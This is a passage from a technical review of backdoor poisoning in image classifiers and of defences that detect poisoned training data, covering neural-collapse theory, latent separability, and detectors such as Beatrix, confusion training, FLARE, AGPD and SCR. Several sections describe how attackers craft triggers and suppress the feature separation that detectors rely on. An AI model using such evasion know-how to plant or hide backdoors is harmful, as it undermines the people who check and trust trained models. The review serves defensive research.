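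Another experiment suggests that a backdoor does not need an asymmetrical final layer. Gu, Javidi and colleagues fixed the final layer's weights in the ideal, evenly spaced arrangement and trained the other layers on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The backdoor still worked on 90.7% of triggered images, compared with 95.1% in an ordinary network. The researchers take the lower rate as support for their argument that backdoors and collapse are incompatible, but a rate above 90% is better evidence that a backdoor can work with symmetrical weights.

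They also use the ideal arrangement to repair networks. They replace the final layer with randomly oriented, evenly spaced weights, freeze it, and train the other layers on a small clean set. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, this cut the attack success rate from 95.1% to 2.9%. Ordinary retraining on the same clean data cut it to 10.0%, so much of the improvement did not require the new weights.

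### Where triggered images land

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, measured the features more directly, using a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoned data and aeroplanes as the target class. The table gives distances from the mean of clean aeroplanes, and the spread is the square root of the total variance.

| Class | Distance, clean | Distance, triggered | Spread, clean | Spread, triggered |
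|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | 0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Cars | 5.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Deer | 5.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Ships | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Trucks | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Across all nine source classes, the trigger reduced the distance from 5.1–6.2 to 1.1–1.8. The means of any two classes' triggered images are therefore at most 3.4 apart. In every class, the triggered images also varied less than the clean ones. If the trigger had added a signal without changing the other content, the groups would have kept their original distances and spread. Most of the source-class content seems to have disappeared from the features, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

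The aeroplanes fit that explanation less well. The network already classified them correctly, yet the trigger moved their mean by 1.9. About 1.4 of this was in the direction of the clean mean, judging by the lengths of the two mean vectors. The triggered means of the other classes lay only about 0.2 to 0.9 beyond the clean aeroplane mean in that direction. The trigger therefore appears to add to the evidence from the image's content, which still has some influence.

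A typical clean aeroplane lies about 2.2 from the class mean. If we combine distance and spread, triggered images from eight of the nine source classes lie only 1.5 to 2.1 from it. A detector that flags the images furthest from the mean would therefore flag clean aeroplanes first.

A detector that measures variation along the right direction could still succeed. If the features of clean aeroplane images varied equally in 50 directions, their standard deviation in each would be about 0.31, and the poisoned means would be 3.5 to 5.8 standard deviations from the clean mean. If almost all the variation lay along the line between the clean and poisoned means, the distance would be less than one standard deviation. Granziol reports only the total spread, which does not show how close this network was to either case.

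### What the kernel theory covers

Granziol's mathematical model is kernel ridge regression, which predicts a number for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. It describes very wide neural networks under certain conditions. In the model, m nearly identical poisoned examples all have the label y. They change the prediction for a triggered input by

Δf = k₀ y m / (nλ + k₁ m)

where k₀ is the similarity between the input and the poison, k₁ is the poison's similarity to itself, n is the number of training examples and λ controls how strongly the model avoids fitting individual examples. The effect grows in proportion to m at first, then levels off.

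Granziol then asks whether the backdoor would show up in how sharply the loss changes as the input changes. For a common kernel in which similarity falls with distance, the backdoor's contribution to this curvature is

(r² / ℓ⁴) × (Δf)²

where r is the distance between the triggered input and the poison, and ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls. When r is a tenth of ℓ, the similarity is still 99.5%, so the backdoor keeps almost all its effect. But as r shrinks to zero, the curvature disappears and the backdoor becomes invisible to methods that look for it there.

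The argument uses neural collapse to justify a small r, since training should pull triggered inputs and poisoned training examples towards the same point. But r is the distance between triggered examples, while detectors that use h(x) depend on the distance between poisoned and clean examples, which the theorem does not bound. Its assumption that poisoned examples form a tight cluster could even help a clustering detector. Granziol also does not quantify how much the measured departures from complete collapse affect the theory.

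### A neuron that learns the trigger

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, solve a smaller model exactly. It has one neuron,

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

which predicts the source class if f is positive and the target class if it is negative. The two clean classes follow bell curves around μ and −μ. The attacker takes a fraction π of the source class, adds a trigger αv to each example and changes its label. The linear part can represent the ordinary difference between the classes, while the squared part can learn to detect the trigger.

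Without poison, training sets β to zero. A little poison makes β negative, with magnitude proportional to π, so a large value of u · x pushes the prediction towards the target class. This happens only if u overlaps with the trigger direction v. The poison creates a trigger detector that the clean network did not have.

The detector makes attacks easier. Let A be the trigger's size after whitening. Training makes β proportional to πA², and a triggered input has u · x of about A, so the detector changes the output in proportion to πA⁴. In a purely linear model, the change is proportional to only πA². With a hundredth as much poison, the linear model needs a trigger ten times as large, while the model with the detector needs one only about 3.2 times as large. Clean accuracy does not change in proportion to π in either case, so measuring it does little to reveal the attack.

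In this model, the poison separates. If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, both clean classes have an average u · x of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the poison has an average of A. If the model classifies the clean classes with 93% accuracy and the backdoor works 90% of the time with 1% poison, the limiting formula gives an A of about 6.

That is not enough to satisfy the lemma of Tran and colleagues. The whitened distance from poison to clean target examples, including the difference between the classes, is about 6.7, while the lemma requires 24.5. With 0.01% poison, the distance is about 19 and the lemma requires about 245. A backdoor can work far below the required distance, and the gap widens as poison becomes rarer. Detection might still succeed when the condition is not met, as it did on CIFAR-10.

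The exact results set u to the direction that best reveals the trigger instead of deriving it from training. When Seddik and Seddik trained u as well, its overlap with the trigger was 60–95% of the maximum. They also found that weaker triggers could attack networks with learned features than networks with frozen features, at every poison rate, on Gaussian data and three image collections. These comparisons measure attack success, not distances in h(x), and the theory does not cover networks with hidden layers.

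### Stronger triggers can leave weaker signals

The dominant-signal explanation might suggest that a more prominent trigger always produces a stronger learned signal. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, show that this is wrong for linear classifiers. They vary the trigger's strength α during training but keep it fixed at test time. With squared loss, the weight that the classifier gives the trigger is approximately

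aα / (b + dα²)

where a, b and d do not depend on α. The weight rises, reaches a peak and then falls, because a strong trigger needs only a small weight to produce the right training label. Its total effect on a poisoned training example, α times the weight, approaches a limit of a/d. Training thus makes the signal strong enough to fit the poison, but not arbitrarily strong.

A ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison behaved similarly. Averaged over 25 runs, attack success peaked at an intermediate training strength and then declined.

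Flynn and colleagues also found that triggers work best in directions where clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, although they say the opposite in their discussion. This fits Hayase and colleagues' observation that poisoned data often differ from clean data in directions of low variance. But Flynn and colleagues' result concerns directions in the input, which a deep network can rearrange before its last layer.

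### Which explanation fits, and whether separation is guaranteed

The evidence favours a combination of the shortcut and dominant-signal explanations. The network seems to learn a separate trigger detector, whose output is then weighed against the evidence from the image's content. This would explain why, in Tang and colleagues' tests, the trigger sent almost all random images to the target class but only about half of real traffic signs. It also matches Granziol's measurements, in which triggered images lost most of their source-class features but triggered aeroplanes still differed from the other triggered images. The shortcut explanation better describes the features, while the dominant-signal explanation better describes how the trigger overrides the image's content. But most of the direct evidence about features comes from one network.

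In standard attacks, the model often learns the backdoor separately from the ordinary task, but a backdoor does not require this. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes earlier work that identified orthogonality as a key characteristic of backdoors, meaning that the training updates for the backdoor and the ordinary task point in unrelated directions. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), existing defences are especially vulnerable to attacks with low orthogonality.

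A backdoor needs its trigger to change an image's features. *When the World Lies* (2026) attacks models that predict the results of a robot's actions, and a trigger failed when it was too faint to separate triggered inputs from clean ones in the latent representation. But this requirement, like the bound on the shift, does not determine how far the poisoned examples lie from the clean target class.

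None of these results guarantees that a deep network's features will separate poisoned examples from clean target-class examples. Under complete neural collapse, a network can fit every poisoned label while giving both groups identical features. Any guarantee would therefore need an assumption about how much of the difference between the groups remains in the features after training.

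## 2021–2023: Poison that does not form its own cluster

No theory guarantees that the poisoned and clean examples of the target class will form separate groups in feature space, so detectors have to assume it. This assumption is called latent separability. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes detection as a search for the rule that catches the most poison while keeping the false positive rate below a limit ε. In these terms, latent separability means that some rule based on h(x) catches nearly all the poison even when ε is small.

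Suppose the clean and poisoned examples both follow normal distributions with a variance of 1 in every direction, and their means are a distance D apart. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best rule catches 95% of the poison if D is 4, but only 37% if D is 2. These figures do not depend on the amount of poison, but the defender has to find the rule without knowing which examples are poisoned, and this is harder when poison is rare. A detector can therefore fail even when the two groups are well separated.

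### Where separation is weak

Qi and colleagues tested the older detectors on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. For each attack, they tried to use the least poison that still gave a high success rate. The table shows the share of poison each detector found, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Data | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger (BadNets) | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
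| Fixed trigger (Trojan) | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean-label (CL) | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean-label (SIG) | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Clean-label (SIG) | Signs | 80% | 61% | 64% | 39% |
| Varying trigger (Dynamic) | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 68% | 96% | 100% |
| Varying trigger (WaNet) | CIFAR-10 | 95% | 87% | 88% | 89% |
| Varying trigger (WaNet) | Signs | 0% | 54% | 93% | 0% |

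In the second row, Activation Clustering found none of the poison, but SCAn and SPECTRE found all of it from the same kind of features, so the clean and poisoned groups were separate and the older method missed them. Rare poison can also separate less clearly. Qi and colleagues plotted the features of images with a blended trigger, and the two groups were harder to tell apart when poison made up 0.1% of the data than at 1%.

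Clean-label poison contains no source-class content, so only the trigger and any added distortion set it apart from clean images. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), attackers also design these images to lie on or near the ordinary data. Clean-label poison can still form a separate cluster, as it did when Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) plotted CIFAR-10 features in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*. The poison in that plot made up a quarter of its class.

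A trigger that varies between images need not shift them all in the same direction. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, studied an attack in which a second network generates a different trigger for each image. The classifiers still correctly labelled 81–96% of images carrying a trigger made for a different image. The poisoned and clean features overlapped heavily, and the older detectors did badly. This attack requires more control than supplying poisoned data, because the attacker trains the trigger generator together with the classifier. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, where the attacker controlled only the data, SCAn and SPECTRE found nearly all the poison from one attack with varying triggers on CIFAR-10.

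A diverse target class can also hide poison among its natural variation. Poison still separated in the earlier tests on merged digits and on merged cats and dogs, but those classes were only mildly diverse. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* notes the opposite error, in which SCAn splits a widely scattered clean class in two and flags it as poisoned.

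How well poison separates from clean data also depends on the dataset, the network and the layer. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) found that Spectral Signatures was the best defence overall on CIFAR-10 but failed on traffic signs. For one attack, Qi and colleagues saw much stronger separation in a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters than in a ResNet-20 with 270,000. *FLARE* (2024) describes an attack whose poison separates more clearly in early and middle layers than in later ones.

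*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* showed that an attacker who controls only the training data can deliberately suppress most of the separation between poisoned and clean samples in latent space.

### Backdoors that look like natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger is just another feature of the data, so without assumptions about the data or the attack, a defender cannot find any other property that all poison shares.

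Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to classify other images as cats if they contained a hat. The altered training set was plausible, since some cats in photographs wear hats. They also point to backdoors that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

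A detector that uses only the dataset must give the same answer for the same dataset. If someone could have collected the hat photographs honestly, a detector that flags them will sometimes flag honestly collected data, and one that doesn't flag them will miss the attack.

Existing defences therefore all depend on assumptions, which Khaddaj and colleagues sort into four groups:

- Poison separates in feature space, which attackers can prevent.
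- The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch, which the hats do not.
- Poison does not help the model classify clean data, which may be false of clean-label poison.
- Every feature the model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can alter. This permits mathematical guarantees but is unrealistic, because many useful features are rare.

### The strongest feature in the data

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains cat ears. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature when k training examples have it. The margin is the logit of the labelled class minus the largest other logit. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

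s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

For a trigger with p poisoned examples, g(0) is low because a network trained without poison does not give triggered images the attacker's label. If the backdoor works, g(p) is high, so the margin must rise quickly somewhere between 0 and p poisoned examples. If another feature with as many examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason to flag the weaker one instead.

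To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. For each training example z, they then fit a linear model that predicts its margin from which examples were in the training set. The weight w_z(i) is the estimated effect on z of including example i. The strength of the feature shared by a group of examples is approximately

average over z in the group of [average w_z(i) inside the group − average w_z(i) outside it]

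A group is therefore suspicious if its members help the network fit each other much more than other examples do. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the group with the highest score on this measure is the poison if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature and the linear models are accurate enough. Finding that group exactly is too slow, so they start from random groups and swap examples in and out as long as the score rises. They repeat this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, then remove the 10% of examples that appear most often in the resulting groups.

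They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1.5–10% poison. Without a defence, the networks classified 11–76% of triggered test images correctly. After they removed suspected poison and retrained the networks, this rose to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Activation Clustering had almost no effect on the four attacks that changed labels. But ISPL, an earlier method which assumes that poison does not help with clean data, restored more accuracy on triggered images than their method did against six of the eight attacks. Their method was better only against two clean-label attacks that did not distort the images.

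The assumption initially failed for one attack with 5% poison. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was about zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead, which raised the AUROC between the estimated strength and the true poison from 0.609 to 0.993. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender would not know this and might have to repeat the compute-intensive training with several subset sizes.

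### How far the impossibility argument reaches

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a formal limit on detectors that have to work against every attack. They give the detector the whole training set and exact knowledge of how clean data are distributed, and ask only whether the set contains poison. They also require the clean and poisoned distributions to be almost entirely different. Even so, for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack that requires at least about

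N = √(β |X| ln(1 / 2α))

training examples. Here |X| is the number of possible examples, α is the error rate, and β limits how much the two distributions may overlap. For images of CIFAR-10's size, |X| is about 10^7398. With an error rate of 10% and β = 0.001, the detector would need at least 10^3697 training images. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can guarantee to do better than guessing.

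To see why the requirement is so large, suppose clean images are spread evenly over all possible images, and poisoned images are spread evenly over an unknown thousandth of them. Every poisoned image could also be a clean one, so the detector has no evidence until images start to repeat.

By contrast, an honest dataset of real photographs would hardly ever include a stickered stop sign labeled "speed limit", and if poisoned examples never occur in clean data (β = 0), the limit disappears. A defender does not know the exact distribution of clean data, but some knowledge of it may be enough. Pichler and colleagues also prove that, for restricted families of distributions, a detector with enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows the attack. They stress that their result does not rule out detection in specific settings.

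Khaddaj and colleagues' argument likewise rules out a universal detector, but a less general one could still be useful. The hats are hard to detect partly because the labels are correct. If the attacker had put hats on dogs and labelled them as cats, the labels would contradict the images. The argument is also about distinguishing an attack from an accident, which a defender may not need to do, because a network that classifies anything with a hat as a cat is vulnerable either way.

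### Beatrix: comparing products of features

Ma and colleagues' detector, Beatrix, looks for unusual combinations of features. Let v be the output of a layer, with one row for each of its n channels and one column for each position in the image. The Gram matrix is G = vvᵀ, with entries

G_ij = Σ_k v_ik v_jk

Each entry G_ij measures how strongly channels i and j are active in the same places. Beatrix also uses higher orders, G^p = (v^p (v^p)ᵀ)^(1/p), which give more weight to the strongest activations. The power and the root apply to each entry separately. After pooling, each channel has one value, so G_ij is h_i × h_j. If the features are non-negative, every order then gives the same product, so higher orders add information only in layers before pooling.

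Products of features can separate groups that have the same mean. Suppose images have two features. Clean images are split evenly between points near (1, 3) and (3, 1), and triggered images are split evenly between points near (1, 1) and (3, 3). Both groups have a mean of about (2, 2), but the product of the two features is about 3 for every clean image and about 1 or 9 for triggered ones.

For each entry of the Gram matrices, Beatrix computes the median over clean images of the class and the median absolute deviation (MAD). It sets limits at 10 MADs on either side of the median. A value s between the limits scores zero, and any other value scores

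(lower limit − s) / lower limit, or (s − upper limit) / upper limit

In the example, a median of 3 and a MAD of 0.1 give limits of 2 and 4. A product of 1 scores 0.5 and a product of 9 scores 1.25. Beatrix averages the scores over all entries and flags the image if the average is higher than that of, say, 95% of clean images. It tests whether a class's flagged and unflagged images follow different distributions to decide whether the class is a target.

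Ma and colleagues used 30 clean images per class. The table gives F1 scores for identifying the target classes of backdoored networks.

| Method | Signs, fixed triggers | Signs, varying triggers | CIFAR-10, fixed triggers | CIFAR-10, varying triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 92.5% | 11.1% | 79.1% | 42.1% |
| SCAn | 96.2% | 36.9% | 91.4% | 47.1% |
| Beatrix | 96.8% | 91.1% | 92.7% | 90.9% |

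Beatrix is much better against varying triggers, but the last column comes from only ten networks. According to the abstract, earlier methods reached at most 36.9% on varying triggers, but in the full results MNTD, a detector that tests whole models, scored 69.4% on traffic signs.

Beatrix can also check inputs one at a time. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 99.0% of images with varying triggers, and 95.4% of the images it flagged were triggered. Half of the test images carried triggers, so it must have flagged about 4.8% of clean images. At that rate, if only one input in 1,000 were triggered, about 98% of its alarms would be false. On traffic signs, it flagged only about 0.2% of clean images.

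The method still worked with eight clean images, and with up to five poisoned images among the 30 supposedly clean ones. It assumes that triggered images have products outside the normal range for their predicted class, though the two groups need not have different means. It therefore still relies on separation, but in a larger space than h(x).

### Confusion training: making clean data hard to fit

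The detectors described so far mostly train a network in the usual way and then look for traces of poison. Qi and colleagues point out that the defender controls the training and can choose it to expose the poison. Their method, confusion training, needs a small set of clean images:

1. Train a network on all the untrusted data, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Continue training on batches of untrusted data with their given labels, mixed with batches of clean images with random wrong labels.
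3. Discard the untrusted examples that the network now fits worst, and repeat step 2 on the rest.
4. Flag the examples whose given label the network still predicts.

The loss in step 2 is

[loss on untrusted batch + (λ − 1) × loss on mislabelled clean batch] / λ

with λ above 2, so the mislabelled images count for more. They teach the network that a sign's ordinary appearance does not predict its label. None of them has the attacker's sticker, so nothing contradicts the rule that a sticker means "speed limit". The network should eventually fail on ordinary signs but still predict the labels of the poisoned ones. Discarding clean examples in step 3 strengthens this effect, because poison makes up a growing share of what remains.

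The wrong labels change at every step so that the network cannot memorise them. They also never include the correct label, which pushes accuracy on clean images below chance and so reduces false alarms. The clean images can be unlabelled, because the network from step 1 can label them. The method further reduces false alarms by flagging only examples in classes that appear to be targets.

Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on traffic signs, the method found at least 94% of the poison on average and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of clean examples. After retraining, attack success was always below 5%. The method also worked against clean-label poison and varying triggers. In two attacks designed to suppress separation, it found 94–98% of the poison, while Activation Clustering and SCAn found none. On data without poison, it flagged 2.2% of CIFAR-10 and 3.3% of the traffic signs.

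These tests used 2,000 clean images. With only 250, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 sometimes rose to about 20%, although the retrained networks still reached 91% accuracy. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 gave stable results, but VGG16 and DenseNet121 often failed. Qi and colleagues attribute the failures to these two networks being harder to train.

Confusion training replaces the separability assumption with two others. The backdoor must depend on something absent from the clean images, and the network must still be able to learn it after random labels break the ordinary link between images and labels. This partly addresses the problem of the hats. If the clean set contains enough cats with hats, the random labels should also break the link between hats and cats, so the method would treat hats as an ordinary feature. If the set contains no hats, the method may flag images with hats, whether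 or not an attacker added the hats.

### Decoupled training: learning features without labels

Huang and colleagues prevent the backdoor from forming instead of looking for it afterwards. They blame the usual practice of training the feature extractor and the final layer together on the labels, which lets the network learn features for the trigger and draw the poisoned images together. They therefore train the two parts separately, without any verified clean data:

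1. Train the feature extractor without labels. Their method, SimCLR, makes heavily altered versions of each image and trains the extractor to give versions of the same image similar features.
2. Freeze the extractor and train the final layer on all the labels. Keep the half of the examples with the lowest loss as credible.
3. Remove the labels from the other half and fine-tune the whole network on both halves.

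After the first step, a stop sign with a sticker should lie near other stop signs, even though its label is "speed limit". In the earlier algebra, the trigger now causes only a small shift δ. The final layer can't easily assign the stickered sign to one class and its clean neighbours to another, so the poisoned example has a high loss and probably loses its label in the third step. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) similarly cleans datasets by looking for examples whose labels disagree with their neighbours' labels.

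On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 98–100% to at most 1.7% for three attacks that change labels. Huang and colleagues write that ordinary accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the losses they report in their results are 2.0 to 3.1 points. On a subset of ImageNet, attack success fell to at most 0.33%, and accuracy rose or fell by about a point or less.

Further experiments confirm that the label-free features matter most to the defense. When Huang and colleagues trained the extractor with labels and kept the other steps, the attacks still succeeded 98–100% of the time. With label-free features and an ordinary final layer, the attacks succeeded 5–12% of the time, but accuracy was only about 82%. The last step raised accuracy to 91–92%.

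The method also cut the success rate of a clean-label attack from 99% to 0.3%. Conflicting labels cannot explain this, because the labels in that attack were correct. Huang and colleagues think that the heavy alterations in the first step damage the trigger, so the extractor does not learn to represent it. The method therefore assumes, instead of separability, that label-free training captures an image's ordinary content and that it largely ignores the trigger. To test the second assumption, Huang and colleagues optimised a trigger to form its own cluster in label-free features. It worked 99.7% of the time on an undefended network, but only 1.0% against their method. They suggest that the trigger was tuned to one extractor and lost its effect when the defender trained another from scratch.

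## 2023–2026: Reading several layers and comparing with verified examples

Confusion training and decoupled training change how the network learns. Other researchers kept ordinary training but questioned which layer to examine. Most earlier detectors use h(x), the input to the final linear layer, or a layer close to it. Training pulls examples with the same label together in these late layers, so poisoned and clean examples may differ more at an earlier layer.

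### The layer where clean and poisoned images differ most

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, found that the difference between clean and poisoned features tends to be largest at one layer, which they call the critical layer. An extended abstract with the same title (2024) describes their measurements. They ran six attacks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, using two types of network. At each layer, they averaged the features of clean images of the target class, then computed the cosine similarity between this average and the features of each test image that the network assigned to that class. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

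In the second half of the network, clean images approached their class average first. Triggered images stayed further away until the network responded to the trigger, then moved closer, so the gap was widest partway through. With a small fixed trigger on traffic signs, the gap had almost closed by the last layer of the feature extractor, as neural collapse would predict.

A defender has no triggered images, so Jebreel and colleagues use clean images to locate the critical layer. They find the layer in the second half of the network where the clean images' average similarity rises most from the previous layer. The critical layer is usually that layer or one of the two before it. Their detector adds up each new input's similarities at these three layers and flags the input if the sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for clean images of the predicted class.

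This detector checks inputs to a finished model, not training data. On CIFAR-10, it caught 98.1% of triggered inputs on average and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. On traffic signs, it caught 100% and wrongly flagged 5.9%, while Activation Clustering caught 24.7% and SCAn caught 45.6%. If the sums followed a bell curve, the threshold would flag only 0.6% of clean inputs. The measured rates were higher, so some clean inputs must lie unusually far from their class average.

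Jebreel and colleagues also tried an attack that trains the network to reduce the angle between clean and poisoned features at every layer. Detection fell slightly, but accuracy on clean inputs fell so much that they expect users would reject the network.

### FLARE: unusual activations from every layer

The best layer also depends on the attack. *FLARE* examines attacks with more than one target class. In an all-to-all attack, each triggered image gets the label of the class after its own, so every class is a target. In an untargeted attack, each triggered image gets a random label.

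In plots of an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10 with a fixed patch, poisoned images were separate from clean ones at the sixth and tenth layers, but not at deeper ones. With a trigger that warps the image, most layers showed no clear separation. The label in an all-to-all attack depends on both the trigger and the image's content, so the network has to combine them. This may explain why the poison does not end up in one place.

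FLARE therefore uses all the hidden layers, and needs no verified examples:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. At each layer, measure how unusual every activation is for its channel.
3. For each image, keep the most unusual value from each channel and join the values from all layers into one vector.
4. Reduce these vectors to a few dimensions and divide the whole dataset into two clusters.
5. If the larger cluster is not stable enough, leave out the last layer and repeat step 4.
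6. Flag the more stable of the two clusters as poison.

Step 2 relies on batch normalisation, a common component that stores the mean μ and variance σ² of each channel. FLARE replaces an activation a with its density under a bell curve with that mean and variance:

exp(−(a − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

The published formula lacks the square, but the method requires it so that both unusually small and unusually large activations get a low density. Step 3 can then take the minimum.

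In step 4, FLARE uses UMAP, which reduces the number of dimensions and is designed to keep neighbouring points together. HDBSCAN then clusters closely packed points, gradually raising the required density so that loose clusters break up. A cluster's stability is the range of densities over which it stays in one piece. FLARE's developers expect poisoned images to form the more stable cluster because they share a trigger.

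Step 5 is necessary because the last layers separate the classes. If clean images form several tight groups, one of them could look more stable than the poison. In one test, the false positive rate rose from 0% to 20% without this step.

*FLARE* reports results for 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison. The method found at least 95% of the poison in 21 of them and 80.5% in the other, and never flagged more than 0.3% of clean images. In the 14 all-to-all and untargeted attacks, neither Activation Clustering nor confusion training found more than 16% of the poison. FLARE added three minutes to a training run of about 23 minutes. However, doubling the threshold in step 5 from the recommended 0.02 to 0.04 raised the false positive rate to 34% in a clean-label attack.

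### Testing clusters and comparing gradients

In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023), Guo, Tondi and Barni dispute the importance of choosing the right layer. They reduced the features with UMAP instead of PCA and found that poisoned samples separated well from clean ones at every layer. Whether a layer appears critical may therefore depend partly on how researchers measure separation.

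CCA-UD divides each class into as many dense clusters as it finds. For each cluster, it computes β, the cluster's average features minus the average features of verified clean images with the same label. It then adds β to the features of clean images from other classes and runs the results through the rest of the network. If most of these images switch to the cluster's class, CCA-UD flags the cluster as poison. When the rest of the network is just the final linear layer, β has to overcome the logit gap to switch an image's class, as does the shift δ that a trigger causes.

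The test does not depend on the size of the cluster, so it can work even when most of a class is poison. On MNIST with a small patch, CCA-UD found 91% of the poison when poison made up 2.5% of the target class, and 100% when it made up 55%. At 55%, SCAn flagged all the clean images and almost none of the poison. But Guo and colleagues set their threshold to flag 5% of clean images. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, that threshold would falsely flag about 2,475 images. The test would fail if the trigger gave poisoned images exactly the features of the target class, because β would then be zero.

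*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients instead of activations. For each example, its method, AGPD, computes how the logit of the example's label would change if each channel at a given layer changed slightly. It then compares the direction of this gradient with that of a verified clean image of the same class. In a target class, the directions vary more than in other classes, and those of the poisoned examples differ most from the clean image's.

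AGPD has to use gradients from layers before h(x). The final layer is linear, so the gradient of class y's logit with respect to h(x) is w_y for every example with that label. In earlier layers, the gradient also depends on the example. AGPD uses the layer where one class's gradients stand out most from those of the other classes.

With ten clean images per class, AGPD detected an average of 96.7% of the poisoned images across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean images. It also detected at least 97% of the poisoned images in two all-to-all attacks. Most of these attacks poisoned 10% of the data, but Yuan and colleagues report that AGPD still detected around 90% of the poisoned images in most attacks when 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

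### SCR: subtracting what clean examples can explain

A poisoned image differs from any clean image in ordinary ways as well as through the trigger. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published SCR, a method that tries to remove the ordinary differences separately for each image. By default it uses 30 verified clean images per class, and works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data and record features from its last block, before the pooling step.
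2. Reconstruct each example's features as a weighted average of the clean references with the same label.
3. Subtract the reconstruction to get a residual.
4. For each class, estimate a shift that some of the residuals share.
5. Select the classes with an unusually large shift.
6. In those classes, flag examples whose residuals reach far enough in the direction of the shift.

In step 2, the weights α_j cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For an example with features h and references c_j, SCR chooses the weights that minimise

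‖h − Σ_j α_j c_j‖² + λ‖α‖²

The second term discourages relying on only a few references.

The earlier two-axis example shows the purpose of this step. Clean images in that example vary widely along the first axis, and the trigger shifts poisoned images by 8 along the second. Suppose the clean references are at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and a poisoned image is at (7, 8). If λ is zero, weights of 0.15 and 0.85 reconstruct the image as (7, 0), leaving a residual of (0, 8). For a clean image at (7, 1), the same weights leave a residual of (0, 1). Subtracting the class average would leave the irrelevant 7 in both residuals. Whitening also reduces the effect of the first axis, but it requires estimating a full covariance matrix.

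Clean examples can still have large residuals if the references do not cover all the ordinary variation in the class. Step 4 therefore looks for a shift shared by many examples. It models the residuals of each class as a mixture of two bell curves with equal spread, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift u, which it estimates by expectation-maximization. Because the first curve is fixed at zero, the verified references define what is clean, so the poison does not have to be the smaller group.

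Step 5 compares the length of u across classes, and selects a class if its value is more than ten median absolute deviations above the median. Step 6 then gives each example the score s = u · r / ‖u‖, where r is its residual. This score follows from the model, because the logarithm of how much better the shifted curve explains r is

u · r − ‖u‖² / 2

which rises with s. To set the threshold, SCR reconstructs each clean reference from the others and scores the residual in the same way. With 30 references, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above their average score.

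Yang and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Each entry gives the average true positive rate, then the average false positive rate.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
| Subtract the average of all references | 90.5% / 0.6% | 77.5% / 0.0% | 44.4% / 0.0% |
| Subtract the nearest reference | 18.1% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
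| Subtract the average of the five nearest | 80.1% / 0.4% | 88.4% / 0.0% | 65.6% / 0.0% |
| Score by the length of the residual | 70.2% / 0.7% | 16.0% / 0.0% | 25.5% / 0.0% |
| No selection of classes | 99.8% / 47.1% | 99.9% / 56.2% | 99.8% / 63.0% |

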